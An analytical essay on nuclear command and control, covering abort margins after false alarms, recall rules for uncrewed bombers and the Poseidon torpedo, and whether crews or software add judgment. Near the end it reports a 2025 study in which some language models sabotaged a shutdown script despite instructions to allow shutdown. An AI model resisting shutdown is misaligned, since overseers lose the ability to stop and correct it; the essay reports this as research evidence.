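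If the time is counted from launch, most of the first judgments in the false-alarm table would have come in time even for a submarine missile, though the eight minutes taken in 1995 would have left no time to spare. A government that wanted to be as sure as Petrov was after 23 minutes would have been too late for the submarine missile and only just in time for the land-based one. For a bomber, even the half hour that officers spent on the 3 June alarm would have made little difference.

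The two minutes for sending and acting may be too short. During the 3 June alarm, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the crew was still carrying out the earlier steps. In November 1979, it took a few minutes to recall the fighters that had taken off, even though it was peacetime and they were close to their bases.

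### Alarms that outlast the decision

The false-alarm table probably understates how long it would take to discover a mistake after a launch, because officials resolved every alarm in it before anyone had launched. An alarm normally starts before the president decides anything. Brown and Lewis give an American president at most 12 minutes to decide on a response. In June 1980, Odom complained in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* of having to respond in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". If officers identify a false alarm in three minutes, the president will probably never hear of it and there will be no weapon to stop.

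A false alarm would lead to a launch only if nobody explained it before leaders had to decide. Barrett includes this condition in a model of accidental war. He assumes that only fairly serious alarms can reach national leaders in calm times, but that in a crisis minor ones count too if operators can't explain them before leaders have to choose. A government that has just launched on a false alarm has therefore already failed to explain it once, and may need much longer than three or six minutes to do so.

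A false report of a missile attack is exposed when the warheads fail to arrive, if not before. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. The radars that should have checked the report were not operating. NORAD learned that the report was false when 9:02 passed and nothing had exploded.

Suppose that a warning system falsely reports Soviet or Russian land-based missiles at the moment of their launch, and that the president fires back 15 minutes later. The warheads should land 15 minutes after that. When they don't, the president knows that the warning was false. If American missiles had abort systems, the margins would be

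land-based missile: 30 − (15 + 5 + 2) = 8 minutes

submarine missile: 15 − (15 + 5 + 2) = −7 minutes.

So even if nobody could explain the alarm, there would be time to destroy land-based missiles in flight, provided the government could tell reliably that nothing had exploded. This is a fairly strong argument for fitting them with abort systems. It also suggests that a president who felt he had to launch on a warning would do better to use land-based missiles, although he would already be under most pressure to launch these because they are vulnerable in their silos.

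But Russia would have seen the American missiles coming. The abort would take effect 22 minutes after their launch. If the Russian president had only as much time to decide as the American president, he would have had to choose whether to retaliate well before then. If he had retaliated, American satellites would now be detecting a real attack, and the American president could no longer conclude that it was safe to abort because the first alarm was false.

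Even false alarms that led to no launch left people confused. Hart and Goldwater found "an air of confusion" at the command posts after officers had decided that the data of 3 June was false. They asked whether the same people could have coped with a real attack that began during that confusion. Scott Sagan argues, according to a National Security Archive summary, that officials might have launched bombers if these alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

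### India's accidental launch

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a conventional supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. The missile, which apparently carried no warhead, came down near the town of Mian Channu and killed no one. Pakistan's military said it detected the missile over India at 6:43 p.m. and that it hit the ground at 6:50, after traveling 124 kilometers inside Pakistan. The flight therefore lasted about seven minutes.

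India did not need a warning system to discover this mistake, because the people at the launcher must have known almost at once that a missile had left. Using the same illustrative times for deciding and acting, the margin would have been

7 − (0 + 5 + 2) = 0 minutes.

It isn't clear that the missile could have been stopped. Pakistan publicly asked whether it had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why the mechanism had not worked. India does not appear to have answered, or to have said that anyone tried to destroy the missile.

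India was also slow to tell Pakistan. Its defense ministry made its first public statement on 11 March, a day after Pakistan's military had announced the incident. The ministry said a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had led to the accidental firing, which it called "deeply regrettable". Although India knew within moments that a missile had gone, it took five months to find out why, or at least to announce it. In August the Indian Air Force blamed departures from standard procedures and dismissed three officers.

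If the missile had been a land-based ballistic missile instead of a BrahMos, and its owner had discovered the mistake immediately, there would have been a margin of 23 minutes, and the owner could have stopped the missile without knowing why it had launched. India's silence is less encouraging, because a threatened country would need to hear within minutes that the launch was an accident.

### Errors that nobody discovers

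All the alarms in the table concerned a physical fact, whether missiles were on their way, and everyone would know the answer within half an hour. A leader can also be wrong about what the other side intends, and may never learn of the mistake.

Barrett describes a possible war in Ukraine in which NATO aircraft bomb Russian command posts to push back Russian troops. Russian leaders think the bombing is meant to stop them from using their short-range nuclear weapons, and respond by using some. NATO's planners did not intend or expect this. The Russian radars and satellites have made no error, and the command posts really have been bombed. Only NATO could tell Moscow that it had misunderstood the purpose of the attack, and Moscow would have little reason to believe NATO.

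A longer flight helps somewhat because it gives governments time to talk. If Russia had sent bombers, NATO could stop the air strikes and explain itself while the bombers were still on their way, and Russian leaders might change their minds. But those leaders could also stay convinced throughout the eight-hour flight that they were right, and then they would not recall the bombers.

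## Whether the order would arrive, and what a vehicle should do when it hears nothing

A government that finds its mistake in time still has to get an order to weapons that may be thousands of kilometers away, and some may not receive it. An uncrewed vehicle that no longer receives messages has a "lost link", and its designers have to decide in advance what it will do then.

### Two rules for silence

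A vehicle can follow one of two rules. Under the return rule, it goes home unless it receives a go order, as American bombers did from 1958. Under the attack rule, it continues to its target unless it receives a recall order.

Suppose 100 vehicles are on their way and any message reaches 95 percent of them, the rate the U.S. Air Force reported for its bombers in 1958.

| Rule | In a false alarm | In a real war |
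|---|---|---|
| Return unless told to go | Headquarters sends nothing; none attack | Headquarters sends a go order; 95 attack and 5 go home |
| Go on unless recalled | Headquarters sends a recall; 95 go home and 5 attack | Headquarters sends nothing; all 100 attack |

Each rule fails five times in a hundred. With the return rule, this means a country at war attacks with 95 weapons instead of 100, while the attack rule results in five nuclear explosions after headquarters has already recognized the alarm as false.

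A government can also make up for the losses under the return rule by sending more vehicles. If it sends 106, about 101 will receive the go order. Even at 77 percent, the success rate in the Strategic Air Command's first tests, 130 vehicles would be enough for 100 attackers. Under the attack rule, extra vehicles make a false alarm worse, because about one in 20 of them will miss the recall.

This calculation assumes that headquarters can still transmit. If an enemy destroys every transmitter before headquarters sends the go order, all 100 vehicles go home under the return rule, and adding more vehicles doesn't help. The enemy therefore has a strong reason to attack or jam the communications. Under the attack rule, the enemy wants the communications to keep working, because the only message he could block is a recall. Governments that expect to lose their headquarters in the first minutes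 of a war will tend to prefer the attack rule.

### The chance of a single stray

An average of five strays in 100 may sound tolerable to a military planner, but one would be a catastrophe. If 20 vehicles are flying under the attack rule and each has a 95 percent chance of receiving the recall, the chance that at least one misses it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent.

If delivery improves to 99 percent, the chance is

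1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 percent.

To bring the chance that at least one vehicle misses the recall below 1 percent, each vehicle would have to receive it about 99.95 percent of the time, missing it only once in 2,000 attempts. Establishing that rate would take thousands of tests, and peacetime tests would be weak evidence of reception during a nuclear war.

These figures assume that each vehicle's radio fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that every receiver works but the only transmitter fails one time in 20. Each vehicle still has a 95 percent chance of receiving the recall, and on average one of the 20 still misses it, but there is now a 95 percent chance that none miss it and a 5 percent chance that all 20 do. A real system would have both kinds of failure, so the 64 percent chance that at least one vehicle misses the recall is probably too high, but that figure leaves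 out the possibility that a single failure makes all 20 miss it.

### When the go order is wrong

The return rule protects against a false alarm only until somebody sends the go order. If a president gives that order by mistake, 95 of the 100 vehicles receive it and fly on. When he tries to recall them, about 5 of those 95 miss the recall and attack. Roughly the same number would attack under the attack rule, because a vehicle that has accepted a go order also attacks unless a message stops it.

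A forged go order has the same effect, and headquarters might notice it later. If the vehicles only receive and never transmit, the first sign of trouble could be their failure to return. An intruder can do this only while armed vehicles are in the air or at sea, so vehicles on permanent patrol would always be exposed, while bombers that take off only in an emergency are exposed for a few hours.

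Designers could make the go order expire by requiring a vehicle to receive it three times, the last time shortly before attacking. A president who changed his mind could then stop sending it. A forger would have to keep transmitting, which would give headquarters more chances to notice. But the system would be less reliable in a real war. If each message had an independent 95 percent chance of arriving, about 86 percent (0.95³) of the vehicles would attack. The enemy would also have longer to silence the transmitters.

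### Reaching an aircraft

Most radio signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them. An aircraft at 12,000 meters can pick up a ground station about 450 kilometers away, but a cruise missile at 50 meters can pick one up only within about 30 kilometers.

The two main ways to reach an aircraft farther off are satellite relay and high-frequency (HF) radio from a ground station. HF radio, at 3 to 30 megahertz, bounces off the ionosphere, an electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. Both can fail in a nuclear war, because nuclear explosions disturb the ionosphere and an enemy can jam or destroy satellites. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a network of long-endurance drones could relay messages in place of satellites.

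Carrying both kinds of radio helps a lot if they fail independently. If each has a 5 percent chance of missing the message, a vehicle misses it on both 0.25 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of 20 vehicles misses it falls from 64 percent to about 5 percent. But a single explosion high in the atmosphere could interfere with both radios, so the real benefit would be smaller.

A low-flying missile such as Burevestnik would need a satellite or HF radio link for nearly all of its flight. Hruby, in *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems* (2019), notes press reports that it could stay aloft for a day or two. The missile could receive messages without revealing its position, but an enemy might detect any reply. If it did not reply, headquarters would not know whether the recall had arrived. A government that had recalled 20 such missiles could not tell the threatened country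 how many, or which ones, were still coming.

### Reaching a torpedo

The ocean is "essentially opaque" to ordinary radio, according to *Extremely Low-Frequency Communications*, Lincoln Laboratory's history of its work for the US Navy. A submerged vehicle can't receive satellite signals at all. Navies therefore use very low frequency (VLF) radio, at 3 to 30 kilohertz, which penetrates a little way into seawater. VLF transmitters need such large antennas that messages mostly go one way, from shore, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Introduction to HF and Lower Frequencies*.

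*ZEVS, THE RUSSIAN 82 Hz ELF TRANSMITTER* gives the depth a VLF signal can reach as 10 to 20 meters in the middle of the Atlantic and more than 40 meters in less salty water such as the Baltic. The data rate is also very low. The US submarine broadcast of the 1990s had up to four channels of 50 bits per second each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Very Low Frequency (VLF)*.

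Fifty bits per second is enough for a recall. At that rate, a 128-bit code takes less than three seconds to send, and sending a different code to each of 100 torpedoes takes a little over four minutes. Water makes it impractical to steer a distant torpedo by radio, but a torpedo near the surface could still receive a one-word order to stop. Mönch's *POSEIDON Reported to Have 2MT Warhead*, an article in the defense press, therefore goes too far when it argues that Poseidon would have to act autonomously in every phase, presumably including the attack, because remote-control signals penetrate water so poorly.

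Poseidon may be hard to reach because it may not be near the surface. Its reported maximum depth is 1,000 meters, which Hruby considers the most credible of the early claims about it. To reach deeper submarines, the United States and Russia built extremely low frequency (ELF) radio transmitters, which operate at around 80 hertz. In December 1972, two Lincoln Laboratory researchers crossed the Atlantic aboard the submarine USS Tinosa with an experimental ELF receiver. While the submarine was submerged, the receiver picked up a 20-character message, the motto of the US Naval Academy, from a transmitter in the United States that radiated less than one watt.

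The message arrived at 0.03 bits per second. At that rate a 32-bit code takes about 18 minutes and a 128-bit code 71 minutes. Sending separate 128-bit codes to 100 torpedoes would take almost five days, so they would have to share one, and anyone who stole it could stop them all. Later stations were more powerful than the test transmitter, but still slow. *RADIO-SIGNALS BELOW 10 kHz*, a radio hobbyist's page, reports that a complete message from Russia's ELF station near Murmansk takes 29 minutes, of which the first 12 seem to signal that a message is coming.

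A ballistic missile would have landed by then, but a torpedo on a 41-hour journey can easily spare half an hour. Depth matters much more. The U.S. Navy (2003) described ELF as its only operational system that could reach "great depths", but it was talking about submarines, which don't dive nearly as deep as 1,000 meters. The depth a radio signal reaches in seawater is roughly proportional to one over the square root of its frequency. If a VLF signal at 20,000 hertz reaches 20 meters, an ELF signal at 82 hertz should reach about

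20 meters × √(20,000 / 82) ≈ 310 meters.

This is only a rough guide, because it assumes both signals are equally easy to pick out at the surface. But seawater cuts the power of an 82-hertz signal by a factor of ten roughly every 30 meters, so even a transmitter ten times as powerful would reach only about 30 meters deeper. A torpedo at 1,000 meters would almost certainly receive nothing.

Submarines partly overcome this problem by trailing a long antenna above them. A US Navy plan from the 1990s, reproduced in FAS's *Shipboard Communications Equipment*, describes floating wires and towed buoys for this. Poseidon would have to trail a wire hundreds of meters upward at perhaps 70 knots. Drag rises with the square of speed, so each meter of wire would face about eight times the drag it would at 25 knots, the speed Lemmer gives for an American Virginia-class submarine. Towing also adds electrical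 noise, which Lincoln Laboratory's engineers had to work to reduce even for submarines.

A torpedo already heading for New York would be harder to reach than a missile submarine, because it has less equipment and moves much faster. A submarine waiting for a launch order does nothing if it misses one, so a gap in reception can't start a war, but the torpedo may carry on if it hears nothing. Some naval officers would object that people exaggerate the difficulty of communicating underwater. Holland (1988), a retired American rear admiral, called it false that "you can't talk to a submarine" and considered communications with missile submarines as good as those with bombers and land-based missiles, and in many ways better. He may well have been right about submarines, which can move slowly near the surface and listen to a broadcast that repeats for hours. The radio room of an American missile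 submarine in the 1990s also held 23 racks of equipment.

The torpedo could slow down and rise at set times to listen. If it listened 10, 20 and 30 hours into a 41-hour journey, Russia could call it off as late as hour 30, but not during the last 11 hours. At a fourth stop at hour 40, it would rise close to the American coast, where the US Navy would be most likely to find it. 凤凰网 reports that Poseidon would be hard to detect at low speed at its working depth, but it would have to leave that depth to hear a radio signal.

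Nilsen writes that a Khabarovsk-class submarine can reportedly carry six Poseidons. If Russia launched all six and each had an even chance of receiving a recall, the chance that all of them would stop would be 0.5⁶, or less than 2 percent.

There is no good public evidence that a Poseidon has ever received an order after launch. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) mentions an apparently aborted test in November 2022, but the crew may have called it off before the torpedo left the submarine.

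Communications on shore could fail too. The United States had only five fixed VLF stations for its submarines in the 1990s, and an enemy would know where they were. The Navy also had aircraft that could relay VLF messages if the stations were destroyed. Without such a backup, an enemy could cut off every torpedo at once by destroying a few stations.

### A drone that came down in Iran

Under the return rule, an aircraft that loses its link should fly home. Horowitz and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee control, citing an American RQ-170 stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011. Iran obtained the drone's secret technology, and would also have obtained a nuclear weapon if the drone had been carrying one. The weapon's locks would probably have prevented a nuclear explosion, but the United States would have had to explain to the world why one of its nuclear weapons was in Iran.

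The lesson depends on why the drone came down. If its engine failed, no communications rule could have saved it, and a crewed aircraft might also have crashed. If its navigation failed, or somebody interfered with it, the equipment meant to bring it home was at fault. We can't estimate from one crash how often drones lose their links or fail to return afterwards. An air force would have to count the lost links over many flights and record what each drone did next.

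### Why going home can go wrong

A drone that flies home by itself must navigate accurately. If it made the same 20-degree heading error as the B-52 that strayed toward the Soviet Union in 1962, it would be about 1,000 kilometers off course after flying 3,000 kilometers. Headquarters could not correct the error if the drone had lost its communications link. An enemy might also cause such an error by faking satellite navigation signals.

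Designers also have to decide how long a drone should wait before it turns back. In October 2010 an American launch control center lost contact with 50 missiles for nearly an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. If 50 drones lost their links for as long, a 30-minute limit would send them all home because of a minor fault, while a two-hour limit would keep them all flying. But in two hours a drone flying at 900 kilometers an hour could travel 1,800 kilometers without a link, perhaps toward its target. Circling while it waits would be safer, if it has enough fuel and is not already in a dangerous place.

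An enemy who learned that the drones return home when they hear nothing could use jamming to send them back at any time. This is less dangerous than having the drones attack when they hear nothing, but a government whose drones had been sent home this way several times might be tempted to change the rule.

The flight home can also look like an attack. Fifty nuclear-armed drones that suddenly changed course together would alarm anyone watching them on radar, and the shortest way home might take some of them toward another country's airspace. Their own side's air defense crews could mistake them for enemy cruise missiles, since they would be approaching during a crisis without answering the radio. Prearranged routes and altitudes could reduce the danger, but an enemy who discovered them could send missiles along the same routes. In a war, the drones' home airfield might also have been destroyed.

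Returning home would be even harder for a torpedo. The submarine that launched it has probably moved, and no port would accept a two-megaton warhead arriving underwater without contact. The closest alternative is for the torpedo to disarm itself and sink. The owner would then have to recover a warhead and a reactor from the seabed, and the threatened country would have to trust the owner's claim that the torpedo had stopped.

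### What a thief could do with the link

The main security argument for cutting the link is that a vehicle without a receiver can't accept a forged order. But Horowitz and colleagues point out that intruders could also tamper with the vehicle on the ground or put malicious code into the software that maintenance crews use. Cutting the link wouldn't prevent either, and it would leave the owner unable to recall the vehicle. If somebody has already tampered with the vehicle, the link may be the owner's only way to stop it.

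How much damage a stolen link could do depends on the orders the vehicle accepts.

| Order a thief can send | What the vehicle does | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Returns, ditches or disarms itself | The owner's retaliation fails |
| Go, to a target set before launch | Attacks the target its owner chose | A nuclear war that the owner did not order |
| New target | Attacks wherever the thief chooses | An attack on any country in range, including the owner |

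A thief whose stolen codes could only stop a weapon could not use it to kill anyone. He could disarm the country during a war, and the Strategic Air Command refused destruct codes for its missiles because of that danger. But in peacetime he could only interrupt some patrols, which would warn the owner that somebody had the codes.

If someone who takes over a weapon can choose a new target, a third party could start a war between two countries by using one's weapon to attack the other. Horowitz and colleagues describe this risk but consider it less likely than the others. The country under attack would see whose weapon it was and might retaliate before the owner could prove what had happened.

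The safest receiver would be connected only to the equipment that disarms the weapon or turns the vehicle round, and not to the computer that stores its targets. If one computer handled both stop orders and targets, and relied on software to reject new targets, an intruder might be able to rewrite that software. A stop order should also be final for that flight, so that a forged go order could not reverse it.

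The return rule can't work with a link that only stops the weapon, because a vehicle that goes home unless it receives a go order must have a receiver that can start an attack. A vehicle under the attack rule needs only a stop order. The return rule is therefore safer when communications fail but more dangerous when somebody steals the codes. It still seems the better choice for an aircraft, since radio links break down much more often than anyone steals nuclear codes, but it makes protecting the go order extremely important. Setting the target before launch would help, because a thief could then start only the attack that the owner had prepared.

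A Poseidon torpedo aimed at a city could use a receiver that accepts only a stop order. Russia has suggested using Poseidon against aircraft carriers, which might require a more dangerous kind of link, one that lets somebody send the torpedo a new target.

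## What a crew adds beyond a radio link

A radio link lets headquarters send orders to a weapon. People aboard can also act when no order arrives, or when an order looks wrong. In September 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded America's bombers and land-based missiles, told an Air Force conference that he wanted pilots in the new B-21 bomber. According to *Air Force Wants to Keep Man in the Loop with B-21 Raider* (2016), he liked "the man in the loop", "particularly as we do the dual-capable mission with the nuclear weapons". (A dual-capable aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.)

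Rand didn't explain why. A month earlier, the defense analyst Alexander Velez-Green had argued that militaries should automate many things, but not nuclear bombers, in *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. He was worried about Russia, where unnamed officials had talked of a hypersonic nuclear bomber with an uncrewed version, though nobody had confirmed their account.

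### What people aboard can do

Velez-Green developed the argument further in 2019 with Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Their main concern is custody. They argue that a government that sends an armed drone on patrol has in effect left the decision to start a nuclear war to a radio link and onboard software, because nobody aboard has physical control of the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) describes a small US Army drone that flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver in 2017 after its operators lost contact. A crew would have noticed that the radio was dead and landed. In Popular Science's *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?*, a senior defense official likewise said that aircraft with pilots aboard land where the pilots want them to.

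People aboard can also disconnect equipment that has gone wrong. Horowitz and colleagues mention hardware cut-outs, which physically break a circuit so that malicious software can't override them. Airliners have similar switches. In October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia used them on a Boeing 737 MAX whose software kept pushing the nose down, and landed safely. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, didn't use the switches and crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The switches help only if the crew works out what is wrong. A flying wing such as the B-2 also needs its computers to stay stable in the air, so its crew could disconnect a radio or a weapon-release circuit but not the flight controls.

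A crew that doubts a go order, because it arrives in a calm week or names a target that makes no sense, can ask headquarters to repeat it. Melvin Deaile, a retired B-2 pilot, wanted someone aboard who could look at the target and correct the coordinates before dropping the bombs, according to *Former B-2 Pilot to Air Force* (2016). He also wanted pilots who could save a failing aircraft, as Chesley Sullenberger did when he landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. Saving the aircraft prevents a crash with bombs aboard. But both skills also make the bomber more likely to complete its attack, which is harmful if the order was a mistake.

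A drone with a two-way link could automatically confirm that it had received a recall, but a crew can also answer questions that nobody programmed a drone to answer, such as whether the bombs are already unlocked or why the aircraft is off course.

| What a crew can do | After a mistaken order | After a forged order | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep physical control of the weapon | Little help, because the crew is carrying out the order | Little help until the crew suspects something | Flies home and lands |
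| Disconnect a corrupted system | No help, because nothing is corrupted | Helps if the intruder has got into the aircraft's computers | Helps only if the fault is aboard |
| Doubt an order | Helps only if something besides the order looks wrong | Helps more, because a forger may get details wrong | No order to doubt |
| Report back | Confirms that a recall has arrived | Can reveal an order that headquarters never sent | No help |

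A crew therefore helps most when the radio link fails. It helps least when the order was a mistake, because the order is authentic, nothing aboard is broken, and the crew usually knows less than headquarters about whether an enemy attack is under way.

### The submarine B-59

The best-known case of a crew member preventing a nuclear launch happened on a submarine. On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships surrounded one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. B-59 had been out of contact for two days, its batteries were running low, and the heat aboard was becoming unbearable.

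The familiar account comes from Vadim Orlov, who headed the submarine's radio intercept team. He said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided while still underwater that war might have begun, and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard and persuaded Savitsky to surface instead. According to Peace News, Savitsky could not fire without the consent of Arkhipov and the political officer.

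Other accounts put the most dangerous moment later that night, after B-59 had surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told the National Security Archive (2022) that American aircraft and ships startled Savitsky, who thought they were attacking. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but when he tried to go below, a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. Peace News adds that the destroyer USS Cony was flashing an apology for an American aircraft that had fired tracer bullets close to the submarine.

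These accounts differ on how close Savitsky came to firing. Ketov said the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded a torpedo unit aboard B-59, remembered Savitsky reaching the control room and ordering preparations to fire, which stopped only when Arkhipov shouted down to him. Ketov, Leonenko and Orlov did not see what happened on the conning tower.

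Arkhipov did see it, but he avoided the subject. In 1997, in his only known public talk about the incident, he described the searchlights and the gunfire without mentioning his own role. He used the word "nuclear" only when quoting the headline of a newspaper article that had angered him. He did say that a blinded commander might have dived by instinct, and that once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or around it. In December 1962, the commanders wrote a draft report on the voyage that left out the incident.

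In every version, the crew was also a source of danger, because an exhausted captain nearly ordered a launch. Panic at a searchlight would not have been a risk on an uncrewed submarine. Moscow had not ordered an attack, so a launch would have been unauthorized, and Arkhipov had no order from above to refuse. In the later version, he helped because he could see a signal that his captain had missed. He was there partly by luck, since he could travel on only one of the four submarines.

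### Whether a bomber crew has ever stopped a mistaken strike

There seems to be no recorded case of a bomber crew stopping a mistaken nuclear strike in flight. This tells us little about what crews would do, because as far as is publicly known, headquarters has never sent a go order to an armed bomber by mistake. There were also few years in which such a mistake could have happened, since the standing airborne alert ran only from July 1961 to January 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Nuclear Bombs*. From then until 1991, armed bombers stood alert at the ends of runways, but the Air Force didn't allow them to fly.

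A crew would find it hard to recognize a mistaken order, because such an order authenticates exactly as a justified one does. Suppose 10 in every 100 crews would refuse a go order. If crews can't tell mistaken orders from justified ones, 90 bombers still attack after a false alarm, and 10 are missing from the attack in a real war. A radio that failed 10 percent of the time would have the same effect. Refusals improve safety only if crews refuse mistaken orders more often than justified ones, and to do that they need independent evidence.

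A bomber crew that takes off on a false warning of a missile attack might find evidence of the mistake during an eight-hour flight, such as its home base still answering the radio or news broadcasts sounding normal. By then, headquarters would presumably have recognized the mistake too and sent a recall, so the crew's own evidence matters mainly if the recall doesn't reach it. If 5 out of 100 bombers miss the recall and half of those crews turn back anyway, the number that attack by mistake falls from 5 to 2 or 3. That would be a valuable improvement, but nobody has any data on how many crews would turn back.

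There is reason to doubt that it would be half. An air force needs its crews to carry out authenticated orders and doesn't encourage them to ask whether those orders are wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. The "always" requirement is meant to prevent a crew from turning back against a valid order.

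### What a crew can get wrong

Physical custody also means less if the crew doesn't know what it is carrying. In August 2007 a B-52 crew flew six nuclear cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without realizing it. Ground crews had attached the wrong missiles, and nobody aboard noticed before take-off. No accident followed, but during the flight the crew provided no better custody of the weapons than an uncrewed aircraft would have.

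People also trust machines too much. Depp and Scharre note that US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, even though people were in the loop both times. The operators didn't fully understand the automation they were supposed to control. Depp and Scharre also think it unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine passively for hours and then suddenly spot its mistake. This is a problem for any plan in which the bomber flies itself and the crew is there to catch errors. A crew that does most of the flying may stay more alert, but it will also be more tired by the end of the flight.

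A crew can also be the source of unauthorized use. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* attributes the catastrophe in *Dr. Strangelove* partly to Major Kong, the "indefatigable" bomber pilot. In the film, a missile wrecks his radio, so he can't hear the recall. His crew, believing its orders are genuine, repairs what it can, picks a nearer target when fuel runs low, and drops the bomb after Kong frees the jammed doors by hand. The crew's skill and determination defeat the recall, whereas a drone with the same damage might well have crashed or gone home.

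During the airborne alert of the 1960s, no American crew is known to have attacked, or tried to attack, without orders. That is reassuring, but the alert lasted only about six and a half years. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened: after *T* years without one, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*T* a year. Here that gives

3 / 6.5 ≈ 0.46 a year, or one every 2.2 years.

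The real rate was surely much lower, since air forces screen their crews and require several people to act together. But six and a half years without an incident can't show that it was low enough. A drone removes this danger but makes the people who control it from the ground more dangerous.

### Whether software could supply the judgment

Engineers could write some of a crew's caution down as fixed rules. A drone bomber could reject any target that isn't on a list stored before take-off, turn back if its navigation systems disagree by more than a few kilometers, and ignore a go order unless it had already received an alert. Engineers can test each rule separately, but Hruby and Miller explain that a rule-based system can fail completely in a situation that no rule covers. A chip that changed zeros to 2s is one example, because few designers in 1979 would have written a rule for it.

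Software that learns from examples can cover many more situations if there are enough examples. There are no known examples of mistaken go orders, so engineers would have to invent them, and the software might learn to recognize the invented mistakes but miss a real one. Such software is also easier to deceive. A learned system can misidentify what an image shows after a change too small for a person to notice, and an enemy who tampered with the training data could train it to make mistakes. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged learned systems too immature to run nuclear operations without human control.

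The best AI models of 2026 handle unfamiliar problems far better than anything available in 2019, and one of them might well notice something odd that a tired crew would miss. But it might not always stop when told. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research found that some language models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down before they had finished their tasks, occasionally even after the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. The experiment shows that a model can be good at solving problems and still disobey an instruction to stop, but it is weak evidence about software built for a weapon, because it tested general-purpose models on computer tasks.

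Designers could avoid much of this problem by separating the software that judges an attack from the receiver that takes stop orders. The software could refuse or delay an attack but never start one, and the receiver would work independently of it. A malfunction could then hold back a justified attack but couldn't cause a mistaken one.

Military planners would want to know how often that would happen. By the same rule of thumb, they would need about 3,000 simulated justified orders without a wrong refusal to be confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. Even then, the simulations might not reproduce the conditions of a real war. All the drones would run the same software, so an enemy who found a way to trigger a refusal could stop every one of them. A trick is less likely to work on every human crew, because crews differ.

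No government appears to have said publicly that any of its nuclear vehicles carries software that judges whether an order is mistaken. Ballistic missiles have long steered themselves by measuring their own acceleration and, in some cases, sighting on stars, but this only keeps them on course. Poseidon has drawn more speculation. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 2016 Russian article suggesting that the torpedo might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. Sutton, the naval analyst who considers Poseidon close to an ordinary torpedo, thinks its route planning is probably simple, because simple software is more reliable. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues knew of no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own target.

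### The B-21

The United States has had doubts about nuclear-armed drones for years without formally ruling them out. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), a plan for its drones through 2038, said that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed" and that even then the Air Force might not consider using drones for it. The plan called for ethical discussions and policy decisions soon, so that the technology would not develop without guidance.

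The next American bomber, the B-21, could nevertheless fly without a crew, at least in principle. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions*, a 2015 report by the Pentagon's inspector general listed both crewed and uncrewed operation as a formal requirement. The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet, *B-21 Raider*, describes the aircraft as nuclear capable and "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations", but it doesn't say that the Air Force would fly it uncrewed with nuclear weapons on board.

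Rand said he preferred that the B-21 have a crew when it carried nuclear weapons, but he introduced that preference with "If you had to pin me down". On the same day, Randall Walden, who ran the office developing the bomber, treated uncrewed flight as a question of timing. Depp and Scharre overstate Rand's remark when they report him as saying that the B-21 would always have a crew when it carried nuclear weapons. They recognize that his view was not official policy, and they want the Pentagon to adopt it as policy.

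In July 2026 the Air Force decided that the B-21 would fly with two pilots rather than one pilot and a weapon systems officer, a specialist who handles weapons and sensors (Trevithick 2026, *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*). The bomber would have had two people aboard in either case, so the Air Force was not deciding whether to use nuclear drones.

The official reasons also had nothing to do with nuclear safety. The U.S. Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* says that two pilots best suit the bomber's missions. The service also wanted to keep the combat experience of its weapon systems officers, some of whom it will retrain as pilots. Trevithick thinks the automation already in the design might one day allow uncrewed flight. For now, the Air Force plans to begin fielding the bomber in 2027 with a crew that a president could recall, but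 the two-pilot decision does not commit it to keeping people aboard later.

### How far promises of human control reach

Governments have made several promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises concern the decision to use a weapon and do not require a crew aboard the vehicle that carries it.

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review goes further than most in promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to advising a president on starting or ending nuclear use, or to carrying out the president's decision. Carrying out the decision could include flying the bomber and releasing the bomb. But Depp and Scharre ask which actions count as critical and how closely a person has to be involved. An officer in Nebraska who sent the release command to a drone over the Arctic would arguably be in the loop. The promise also covers decisions to end nuclear use,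 so someone might even object to a drone that aborted its attack without a human command, although returning home without orders was the main safety feature of the 1958 procedure.

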